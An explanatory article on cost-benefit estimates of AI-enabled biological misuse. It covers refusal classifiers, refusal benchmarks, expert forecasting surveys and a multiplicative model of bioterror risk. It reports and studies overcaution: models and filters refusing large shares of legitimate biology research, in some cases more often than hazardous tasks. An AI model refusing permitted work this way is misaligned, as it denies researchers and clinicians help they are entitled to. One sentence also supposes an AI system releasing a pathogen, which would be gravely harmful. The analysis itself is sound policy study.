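# Cost-benefit estimates of AI-enabled biological misuse

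## What the estimates measure and what decision they serve

Cost-benefit estimates of AI-enabled biological misuse are attempts to quantify how much artificial intelligence raises the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, and to weigh that harm against the cost of preventing it. A human-caused epidemic is an outbreak that begins with the deliberate or accidental release of a pathogen. Each study sets its own minimum number of deaths for an outbreak to count. The estimates draw on surveys of forecasters, risk models and the methods economists use to value safety. Most concern large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

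Every company that offers an AI model has to decide which biology questions the model will refuse, and these estimates bear on that decision. Refusing more questions may keep the model from helping someone cause an outbreak, but refusing too many stops it from helping the far larger number of people who study disease, treat patients or develop drugs.

Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. Its tests had indicated that the model could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning help beyond what that person could get from other resources such as the internet. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected the blocks to frustrate legitimate users, but accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic and the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months. In August, Anthropic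 retrained its filter, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in its own tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

### Refusals, classifiers and dual use

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help. The safeguard at issue here is refusal. Developers train the model to decline certain requests, and they also run classifiers, smaller automated systems that block user messages and model outputs resembling forbidden material. When one of Fable 5's classifiers is triggered, the request goes to a less capable model, Opus 5. Classifiers often account for most refusals. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a set of routine research tasks. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of them before they reached the model, and the model itself declined only 4%.

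A classifier can err by blocking a harmless request (a false positive) or by letting a dangerous one through (a false negative). Making a given classifier stricter reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Anthropic deliberately blocks some content that is very likely benign, as a safety margin.

Harmful and legitimate biology are hard to tell apart because so much of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used to heal or harm. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came out of research on the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic gives both examples and adds that sophisticated actors know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research. The two uses often differ in the purpose of the person asking, which a classifier has to infer from text and files alone.

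The test by Wintermute and colleagues shows how poorly AI systems can distinguish legitimate from hazardous work. They wrote 61 tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional ones with a hazard hidden in the attached data, then ran them on 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused the legitimate tasks more often. This is probably because published studies of disease are full of words that set off a filter, while the hidden hazards were in data that the filter did not analyse. The legitimate tasks are not perfectly safe, and the benchmark does not treat every refusal of one as a mistake. Even so, a filter that reacts to words can hinder researchers considerably while providing little protection.

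*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) offers a better way to sort biology questions. It divides them into a narrow set that models should refuse to answer for any general user, a set on dual-use research topics that only verified researchers should be able to access, and a broad set of benign or borderline questions that models should always answer. The second set depends on trusted access, which gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions than the public version. Life scientists can apply to Anthropic for such access, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

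The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, where the BioTIER team works, now repeats the test regularly. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) records that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37% of the benign and borderline questions on October 29, 2026 and 57% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. On that measure, the refusals it dropped had protected almost nobody, and a company can drop refusals of that kind without having to weigh harms against benefits.

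Companies have to weigh costs and benefits when better sorting can no longer separate dangerous knowledge from harmless knowledge. Marshall and colleagues describe the boundary between the two as a gradient, not a solid line, and a company has to choose a point on it as its refusal threshold, the level of estimated danger at which a model declines a request. Wintermute and colleagues hold that no single choice is correct and that the right one depends on a cost-benefit analysis that considers the law, institutional values and any other security measures in place.

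Companies already make judgments of this sort, mostly in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and concluded that the company's work to date passed a "societal cost-benefit test". Such ratings don't show how far the risk would have to rise to change the verdict. The risk may well have risen since. In September, WDBO quoted a company report in which Anthropic said it could no longer give an assurance about its newest models that it had given about earlier ones.

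### Probability, marginal risk and expected deaths

The first quantity in a numerical estimate is the probability that at least one human-caused epidemic above a stated size begins in a given year. Biological attacks are too rare for analysts to get this figure by counting past cases, as they can for car crashes. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, interviewed in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, says there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in all of history. Any yearly probability is therefore someone's judgment, or the output of a model that relies partly on judgments.

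*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed experts and forecasters. The median expert put the baseline risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% a year if LLMs acquired several specified abilities. Over a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the baseline rate and 14% at the higher rate (our arithmetic).

The second of those rates includes some risk that would exist without AI. The marginal risk is the risk with an AI system minus the risk without it, here 1.2 percentage points a year (our arithmetic). That figure depends on what "without it" means. Anthropic's February report uses "marginal" for the risk that its own systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and "absolute" for the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. The two can differ greatly. When several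 companies offer similar models, withdrawing any one company's model would change the risk little, so no company's marginal figure includes the risk that the models create together.

Expected deaths are the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its death toll. In an invented example, suppose that of every 100 human-caused epidemics, 99 would kill 200,000 people each and one would kill 100 million. The median death toll, the middle value when the epidemics are ranked by size, is 200,000. The mean, total deaths divided by 100, is 1,198,000, about six times the median. If the probability of such an epidemic were 1% a year, expected deaths would be 11,980 a year, although nobody would die in 99 years out of 100.

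A cost-benefit calculation needs the mean, because the median would be the same whether the worst epidemic killed 300,000 people or three billion. But the mean is sensitive to how often the worst epidemic occurs. In the invented case, one epidemic in a hundred accounts for more than four-fifths of the mean. If that epidemic were one in two hundred instead, the mean would fall to 699,000 (our arithmetic). There are too few past cases for any historical record to show which figure is right.

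A published probability attributed to "the median expert" is the middle estimate on a panel, a median across people rather than possible outcomes. It stays the same however high the most worried members' estimates are, so it may differ greatly from the panel's average.

### The inequality

With these quantities in hand, the decision takes a compact form. Refusing a class of requests pays if

**s × Δp × D × V > B**

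| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Δp | Probability of a human-caused epidemic that AI adds | per year |
| s | Share of that added probability that refusing removes | none (0 to 1) |
| D | Mean deaths per epidemic | deaths |
| V | Value placed on avoiding one death | money per death |
| B | Benefit lost because the model refuses | money per year |

The product of the first three terms is the number of deaths that refusing is expected to prevent each year. Multiplying by V converts this to money, so that both sides have the same unit. In the invented case, suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year, refusals remove half of that, and each death avoided is valued at $10 million. Refusing then prevents 599 expected deaths a year, worth about $6 billion, if we use the mean of 1,198,000 deaths, but only 100, worth $1 billion, if we use the median of 200,000. If the lost research were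 worth $3 billion a year, refusing would be justified using the mean but not the median (our arithmetic), so confusing the two would be enough to reverse the decision.

The formula assumes that D is the same with and without refusals. But refusals might mainly stop novices and not the more capable actors, whose attacks could be the deadliest. In that case, s would overstate the share of deaths avoided. Refusals might also slow work on vaccines, which would make any epidemic worse, including natural ones, which the left-hand side omits.

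B should be calculated with the same subtraction as Δp. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a scientist's request, the scientist still gets an answer from Opus 5 or can try another company's model, so B should include only the difference between the help the scientist wanted and the help still available. Access to other models also lowers s, because malicious users can switch too.

The inequality applies to one class of requests at a time. The values of s and B for blocking questions about virology methods differ from those for blocking questions about a patient's blood test. A single calculation for all biology requests could favour refusing every one, even if nearly all the protection came from blocking a small share of them.

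### Which inputs have published estimates

Estimates of V have the longest record. Economists and government agencies publish a value of a statistical life, which is the amount people would pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled to one death avoided. Estimates of Δp come from the survey of experts and from a model that calculates the probability from six parameters.

Less has been published on D. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* defines the survey's event as an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. That figure is a minimum, so anyone who used it as D would be assuming that every such epidemic only just qualifies. Other forecasts concern much larger events. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) relies on a tournament of 170 people, half of them subject experts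 and half superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their record of accurate forecasts. One question asked about a genetically engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. With about eight billion people alive, that threshold is about 80 million deaths, 800 times the survey's minimum (our arithmetic). Δp and D have to describe the same event, so we cannot simply multiply a probability from one study by a death toll from the other.

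The survey provides some evidence on s, because respondents also estimated how the risk would change under various mitigations. Refusal tests do not provide such evidence, because a model that declines 99% of hazardous test questions does not necessarily remove 99% of the added risk. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) states that its own measurements of refusal and usefulness establish neither the probability of misuse nor any reduction in biological risk. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that models whose weights anyone can download trail closed models by only about four months, and concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models give little practical security if capable, permissive alternatives are freely available.

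There are almost no estimates of B, the value of the help lost when a model declines a question. Refusal rates measure how often a model turns researchers away, but not what each lost answer was worth. *The Returns to Science*, the closest published work, weighs the value of science as a whole against the dangers it may bring. That is a much larger quantity than B.

Companies most often report scores on capability tests, which are not among the five inputs. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude had comfortably outscored world-class experts on a virology troubleshooting test. Such a score measures how well a model answers a set of questions, not how many people would misuse it or how many of those would get past the other obstacles. Anthropic also ran trials in which people drafted plans on paper, and it calls even these imperfect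 proxies for the real world.

A score therefore has to be converted into a change in probability before it can enter the inequality, and so far forecasters have made that conversion by judgment. In the survey, they gave conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume a stated event has happened, in this case that LLMs had reached certain results. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* offers another conversion, based on a randomised trial of novices doing laboratory work with and without an LLM. Forecasters judged that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. With an illustrative baseline of 0.3% a year, that would make Δp 0.3 percentage points (our arithmetic). If they had expected the risk to rise fivefold along with the skill, the same trial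 result would give a Δp of 1.2 points, four times as large.

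## Asking experts and forecasters for the probability

There are too few past attacks to calculate a yearly probability from, so researchers ask people to estimate one. They first define an event and a period precisely enough that all respondents forecast the same thing and somebody could later check the answers. They then recruit a panel, and each member gives a baseline, which is the probability of the event all things considered, including how AI is likely to develop. Members next give conditional forecasts, such as the probability of the same event if an AI system had passed a certain test by a certain date. Finally, the researchers combine the answers into one figure, usually the median.

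The definition of the event can by itself change the estimate greatly. In 2022, a group of superforecasters expected two biological attacks with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, but 0.19 attacks with more than 100,000 deaths, about a tenth as many. We calculated these totals by adding their forecasts for states and for other attackers.

### The 2022 tournament

Those forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which *The Returns to Science* also relies on. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in groups and then revised them. Only 14 of the 80 experts specialised in biological risk, and eight of those 14 were graduate students. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, by Bridget Williams, compares their median forecasts with those of the superforecasters.

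| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' (our arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A natural pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | 3.63% | 8.14% | 2.2 |
| A natural pathogen kills at least 10% within five years | 1% | 0.85% | 0.85 |
| A natural pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than 1% within five years | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
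| An engineered pathogen kills at least 10% within five years | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| An engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

The experts gave higher probabilities than the forecasters in every row except the death of 10% of humanity from a natural pathogen, where the two groups nearly agreed. At each level of severity, the gap was wider for engineered pathogens than for natural ones, and it was widest for extinction. The gap may be wider for engineered pathogens partly because forecasters could start from the historical record when estimating natural epidemics. Most teams put the past rate of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity between 0.1% and 0.5% a year, and most forecasters then adjusted downwards, usually because of modern medicine. For biological attacks, most forecasters counted only past uses that would have met the question's definition,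 which gave a rate of zero on most questions. They then had to argue about how hard it is to make a pathogen dangerous enough and why anyone would choose a weapon they cannot aim.

Group discussions did not close the gap between the superforecasters and the experts. Between the first survey and the last, the superforecasters cut their estimate of the probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen by a factor of ten, while the experts' estimate rose slightly. The institute had kept the questions about extinction and about the death of 10% of humanity out of the discussions because written arguments might have spread dangerous ideas, so the two groups never discussed the question on which they disagreed most. The experts' median is also fragile, since only seven of the 14 experts completed the final survey.

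Some of the answers seem inconsistent. For attacks with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050, the experts' median forecast was zero, lower than the superforecasters'. Yet the experts thought an engineered pathogen was more than twice as likely to kill some 80 million people as the superforecasters did. The later deadline for the 80-million-death question may explain part of the discrepancy. Williams suggests that one or both groups did not connect their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes to disaster, or that the experts had in mind routes that no question covered, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen.

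*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* nonetheless treats the tournament as the gold standard for forecasts of biological catastrophe, on the grounds that the participants had track records, access to expertise and an incentive to do well, though it grants that the forecasts may be wrong. Williams, however, finds it unclear whether the superforecasters or the experts deserve more trust. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and the organisers recruited some of the experts for their interest in existential risk.

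The tournament was also of limited use for making decisions because participants gave only all-things-considered forecasts, which did not show how much of the risk they attributed to AI or to the absence of a given policy. Williams proposed that future surveys collect conditional forecasts as well.

### The 2025 survey

Williams and twelve co-authors surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025 for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of a consortium of engineering biologists, attendees of workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. Fifty-nine per cent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in laboratory biology only. Most had a doctorate.

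Every respondent estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then considered thirteen scenarios, each of which assumed that LLMs had achieved specific results by the first quarter of 2026, leaving about two years for the new ability to affect the world. Some scenarios concerned scores on written tests, and others what non-experts could do in a laboratory with an AI's help. Respondents also forecast when LLMs would achieve each result and how mitigations would change the risk.

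The scenario that drew the most attention involved the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio built it to measure practical knowledge that scientists mostly learn in the lab. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.5% if an LLM matched the best of five teams of virologists on this test, compared with a baseline of 0.3%. The estimate rose by a similar amount for several other abilities.

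The Forecasting Research Institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts', though they were closer in some scenarios than in others. The superforecasters' median baseline was 0.38%, slightly above the experts'. In the virology test scenario, their median rose to only 0.7%. By our calculation, that is an increase of 0.32 percentage points, about a quarter of the experts' 1.2-point increase. But in a scenario that combined several laboratory and planning abilities, the superforecasters' estimate was higher than the experts', at 3% compared with 2.3%.

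A plausible reading is that the two groups agreed that a sufficiently capable AI would be dangerous but disagreed about how much a written test reveals. The superforecasters wanted to see people succeed at something before changing their forecasts much. For the same test result, Δp in the cost-benefit inequality is almost four times as large with the experts' answers as with the superforecasters'.

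### The missed date

Most respondents expected no LLM to match the virologists until after 2030. During the survey, SecureBio was already testing AI systems for this ability. Expert virologists had averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. The researchers then had teams of virologists take the test and found that o3, as of April 2025, matched the best team. An LLM had therefore reached the milestone about two months after the survey closed. Williams and her co-authors think LLMs had probably also reached a second result from the list, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

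SecureBio has since launched a public dashboard on which frontier models exceed its human-expert baselines. An unreleased model that SecureBio tested later scored higher than every other model on the virology test.

Forecasters made similar errors in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. In 2025 the institute scored the 38 tournament questions that had known answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. Although superforecasters forecast well in general, they were worse than the experts at predicting AI progress, on which forecasts of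 AI risk most depend.

Respondents misjudged when the ability would arrive, but they could still be right about how dangerous it would be, so the error does not refute their conditional forecasts. It does undermine the 0.3% baseline, which they gave on the assumption that the ability was probably years away. By their own reasoning, they should have moved towards 1.5% once they learned that it existed. TIME drew that conclusion, reporting in its headline that today's AI "could make pandemics 5 times more likely".

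A forecast conditional on an AI passing the virology test may no longer hold once one has passed. Someone who expects this to happen after 2030 probably imagines a system with the other capabilities AI would have by then. The system that passed was o3, which had the limits of an early-2025 model. On learning this, a respondent could reasonably conclude that the test was easier for LLMs than it had seemed, and lower the conditional forecast. There was precedent for this. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests in the field, though not yet on the virology test.

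A later survey gives some evidence that forecasters did not raise their estimates after o3's result. Once that result was public, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for a study tied to a laboratory trial. Their median probability for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, not 1.5%. These were not the same people as before, some may not have known about the result, and some may have counted on safeguards that companies had since adopted. Still, if perceived risk had risen fivefold, the median should have risen at least somewhat. Questioning the original experts again would test this directly, and the institute told TIME it planned to do so.

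### Why the rise is not the effect of AI

The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is not a reliable measure of the harm that the ability causes, because two problems bias it in different directions.

The baseline is not the risk in a world without the ability. It is a blend of worlds where the ability arrives and worlds where it does not. If q is the probability a forecaster gives to its arrival by the stated date, then a consistent forecaster's answers satisfy

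**baseline = q × (risk with the ability) + (1 − q) × (risk without it)**

Suppose q is 10%. With a baseline of 0.3% and a conditional forecast of 1.5%, the risk without the ability is 0.17%, so the risks with and without it differ by 1.33 percentage points, not 1.2. With these forecasts, q cannot exceed 20%, because the risk without the ability would then be negative (our arithmetic). Most respondents expected the ability after 2030, so their answers could easily meet that limit. Anyone who thought it likely to arrive by early 2026 would have contradicted themselves by giving these two figures.

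The larger problem is that even the corrected gap compares worlds that differ in more than one respect. If LLMs match the best virologists by a certain date, AI has probably advanced quickly in general, with more capable agents, more specialised biological software and better models with public weights. A forecaster who raises their risk estimate on hearing about the test is responding to all of these advances. A company that made its own model refuse virology questions would remove only part of the added risk, so the 1.2 points probably overstate what any single safeguard could prevent. In the other direction, governments and companies may respond to the news with stricter controls, and a forecaster who expects this will give a lower conditional figure than the ability alone would justify.

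The Forecasting Research Institute has acknowledged the difficulty in its newer work. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about catastrophic risk under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 1% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress was slow, and 5% if it was rapid. The figures for a catastrophe by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%. The institute says only that such comparisons "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress, which is the right description because almost everything about the two worlds would differ.

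These figures also cover every kind of AI catastrophe, so they cannot replace the 2025 survey. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, consulted 21 experts in late 2025 for its *AIxBio Horizon Scan*. The scan predicts which biological abilities AI will gain over the next three years but not how many epidemics would follow, so it cannot replace the survey either.

### What a median hides

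In the chart of the 2025 results, the bars around each median are 95% confidence intervals for the median, not the range of opinion. They indicate how far the median might shift with a different sample of similar experts. They would shrink if the institute recruited more people, even if those people disagreed just as much.

Respondents can disagree widely. In the later panel of 77, a quarter put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a threshold 200 times as high. By our arithmetic, the panel's mean must be at least 0.33%. If the highest quarter of estimates averaged 5%, the mean would be at least 1.3%, more than four times the median.

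Expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability, so a decision-maker with no reason to trust one panellist over another should use the mean of their estimates. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* illustrates this approach with a pool that gives every expert's distribution equal weight. But a single careless answer can distort a mean. One expert out of 46 who wrote 50% would add 1.1 percentage points, nearly as much as the whole rise in the published medians (our arithmetic). Medians are protected against this, and in the 2022 tournament they were far more accurate than the typical individual, though the institute could establish that only on questions with known answers. For a rare catastrophe, the few high answers may be careless, or they may come from the few people who have noticed something the others missed.

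Subtracting the median baseline from the median conditional forecast can also mislead. Suppose a panel has three members. One gives 0.3% with or without the AI ability, another gives 1.5% either way, and the third gives 0.1% without it and 1.5% with it. The median baseline is 0.3% and the median conditional forecast is 1.5%, as in the survey, but two of the three members think the ability makes no difference, so the median change is zero (our arithmetic). Nothing suggests that the real panel looked like this. Still, to find out how much risk respondents attribute to AI, researchers have to calculate each person's change before combining the changes.

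### Accidents and the choice of panel

In the later survey, "human-caused" covers accidental as well as intentional releases. An escape from a well-run laboratory would count, although no refusal aimed at terrorists could have prevented it. Subtracting the baseline removes accidents from the estimate only if AI leaves their risk unchanged. If AI draws more people into work with pathogens, or makes laboratories safer, part of Δp would reflect accidents rather than malicious use, and s, the share that refusals remove, would have to be lower.

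The 2022 tournament gives a rough idea of the proportions of accidents and attacks. Biorisk experts expected 0.5 laboratory escapes and 3.4 attacks with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, while superforecasters expected 0.68 escapes and 2 attacks. Accidents made up about 13% of the experts' expected events and 25% of the superforecasters' (our arithmetic). The proportions may differ for the much larger epidemics in the later surveys.

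The later survey's definition also includes outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, however many people die, so its probabilities do not match a death toll estimated only for epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people.

The way experts are recruited may bias their probability estimates upward. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity, or work on biosecurity at think tanks, have mostly chosen the subject because they think it matters. Those who find the threat far-fetched work on something else and are less likely to answer a long survey about it. Williams similarly warned that the tournament's biorisk experts did not represent the field.

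The 2025 panel is less open to this objection than it first appears. It included laboratory faculty, who had no particular reason to be alarmed, and the superforecasters serve as a partial check because the institute invited them for their record in geopolitical forecasting. If selection had inflated the experts' answers, their baseline should have been higher than the superforecasters', but it was slightly lower. The experts gave much higher estimates than the superforecasters in the virology test scenario, which is consistent with the objection, but lower ones in the combined scenario. Selection may have affected how the experts interpreted a test in their own field, but it does not seem to have made them more pessimistic overall.

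### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Forecasters usually earn trust by being right repeatedly, but epidemics of this size are too rare for anyone to live long enough to collect that evidence. Suppose one person puts the yearly risk at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. A year without an epidemic favours the lower figure by a factor of only 1.012, so it would take about 190 such years to favour it by a factor of ten. A single epidemic would favour the higher figure by a factor of five (our arithmetic). Whatever happens in 2028 will therefore be weak evidence of who was right.

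In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti (2025) cites a 2005 survey by the US senator Richard Lugar, in which experts saw a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. That single outcome could not have shown the figure to be wrong, whether or not an attack occurred. Righetti, who also worked on the 2025 survey, adds that cognitive biases can distort such forecasts and that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached very different conclusions from similar models. The literature he reviews recommends explaining how forecasters reached their figures, updating them as evidence arrives and including a range of experts. These practices make an estimate easier to criticise, but they do not provide a record of outcomes to test it against.

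People seem to learn to estimate probabilities accurately by getting feedback. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes that weather forecasters are particularly well calibrated, meaning that events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. They find out every day whether it rained. A biosecurity expert who answers 0.3% has never had a chance to learn whether 0.03% would have been more accurate.

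Researchers had hoped to score people on short-term questions and then give more weight to the long-term views of those who did best. In the tournament's first results, however, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so giving the best forecasters more weight would neither raise nor lower the estimate. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. That rule would have scored well in every year before a catastrophe, so there is good reason not to choose a risk forecaster by such scores alone.

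Williams and her co-authors argue that the results point in a worrying direction even for readers who distrust the exact figures. Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, told TIME that near-term AI "could meaningfully increase the risk of a human-caused epidemic". The survey supports the direction, since the medians of both groups rose when respondents imagined more capable models. But a refusal threshold depends on how far they rose, so the decision to refuse can depend on whether one uses the experts' estimates or the superforecasters'. If the break-even value of Δp, at which refusing is exactly worth its cost, were half a percentage point a year, the experts' answers to the virology test question would favour refusing and the superforecasters' would not.

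## Building the probability from its parts

Two people can both forecast 0.3% a year while disagreeing about how many people could make a virus, how many would want to, and how often an attack would fail. Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy non-profit GovAI, split the probability into parts so that people could argue about each one separately.

His model covers a single kind of attack. An individual, or a group of up to five people acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation, makes and releases a virus, and the resulting epidemic kills more than 10,000 people within three years. That minimum is a tenth of the one in the 2025 survey. The model multiplies six inputs:

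**expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D**

| Input | Meaning | Main sources | Evidence, as Righetti rates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | People with the relevant education and enough money to try | Education and wealth statistics | High |
| L | Share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | Earlier estimates, the 2025 survey | Low |
| O | Share of those who would also succeed operationally, outside laboratory conditions | Records of terrorism and crime, the survey | Medium |
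| R | Share of those who would try in a given year | Past cases, rates of other rare violence, the survey | Low |
| E | Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | Private interviews with experts, an earlier risk review | Low |
| D | Deaths if it does | Records of natural epidemics | High |

### Where the values came from

Righetti estimated the first four inputs separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else. To count the biologists, he began with about 2,600 new American doctorates a year. He multiplied this by 16 years, a figure that allows for smaller past classes and outdated skills, then by 0.6 to count only those with enough money and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. The product is about 87,000 (our arithmetic). He rounded it to 100,000, then raised it to 150,000 after comparing it with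 other sources. The same method gave him 20 million science and engineering graduates and 200 million others.

Laboratory success is much harder to estimate. Some experts told him that even a trained biologist would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could manage. An earlier assessment by 12 experts put the chance of success at 55–75% for highly skilled people and 0–5% for novices. Answers to the 2025 survey imply about 11% for biologists and 1% for science graduates. He settled on 20% and 1%.

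Those rates depend on how long people keep trying. Righetti assumed, based on past terrorist plots and the survey, that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort required doubles. He checked this against data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. Few novices would persist for a year, so an AI system would have to help them succeed within months to change the overall rate much.

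He had no direct data on operational success, so he looked at comparable undertakings. Individuals succeeded in 10 of 48 recorded attempts to obtain a biological weapon. Two of 32 plots to assassinate an American president at least injured the target, and 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded. He chose a success probability of 65% for biologists (67% in his summary tables) and 26% for everyone else.

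The evidence is weakest for how often people would try. A database of past cases contained about two science graduates in 30 years who might have chosen a contagious weapon, which Righetti converted to 0.01 per million people a year. Americans make about 0.1 publicly recorded attempts on their president's life per million people a year. Survey respondents gave much higher figures for biologists, between 1 and 100 per million, but Righetti suspected that some had misread the question, so he treated their answers as an upper limit. His own figures are 0.3 per million for biologists, 0.03 for science graduates and 0.01 for others. Using 1 per million for biologists, the bottom of the survey's range, would nearly triple the baseline risk (our arithmetic).

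At these rates, 20 million science graduates would begin about 18 attempts in 30 years if people who would fail try as often as people who would succeed (our arithmetic). The database that the rates came from has two cases. Undetected or unreported attempts could explain the difference. Specialists told Righetti that, for one toxin, the true American figure was probably more than 30 times the public one. But no outsider can check that, and he expects this input to be among the hardest to improve, except perhaps for governments with secret information.

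The chance that a release becomes an epidemic is the product of three guesses: 40% that a suitable virus is known, 50% that the attacker would pick it and 80% that it would then spread. That gives 16%, which he rounded up to 20%, with a 90% credible interval of 10% to 40%. He withheld most of his reasoning because it is sensitive. The interval looks too narrow, because survey respondents split into two groups over whether a suitable virus is known. By our arithmetic, the estimate would be 40%, the top of the interval, for someone sure that one is known, and zero, well below it, for someone sure that none is.

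The death toll has more data behind it than any other input, but the average varies by source. Most of the historical sources Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Without the rare epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. He used 2.5 million, with an interval from 100,000 to 10 million. This interval and the one for biologists' rate of trying each span a factor of 100. Together, these two inputs account for about three-quarters of the uncertainty, measured on a logarithmic scale, in the deaths that biologists might cause (our arithmetic).

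### Redoing the multiplication

With these values, about 20,000 biologists could carry out an attack (150,000 × 20% × 67%). At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, they would make 0.006 attempts a year, or one every 166 years. The table repeats the calculation for each group. Where a cell has two figures, the second is for the coaching scenario, in which AI helps with laboratory work and planning.

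| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who succeed operationally | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Yearly attempts per million able people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Capable attempts per year (our arithmetic) | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

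The baseline scenario has 0.0081 expected attempts a year. One in five becomes an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.16%, close to Righetti's published 0.15%. Biologists make up a sixth of the people able to carry out an attack but account for three-quarters of the expected attempts. The coaching scenario has 0.0568 expected attempts a year, most of them by science graduates, and the yearly chance of an epidemic is 1.14%, compared with Righetti's 1.05% (our arithmetic).

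The report's summary table mislabels the operational row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". The chapter that derives these figures uses them as success rates. Reading them as failure rates would barely change the baseline, but it would raise the result with AI to about 2.7% a year (our arithmetic). Righetti also says in one passage that he raised the success rate for people without doctorates to 50%, but his detailed tables use 26%. His published results fit 26%, since 50% would give about 2% a year with AI.

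### The AI scenarios

The coaching scenario has two conditions. In a randomised trial, AI must raise by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus within three months. It must also help them write attack plans that a panel of national-security judges scores at 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

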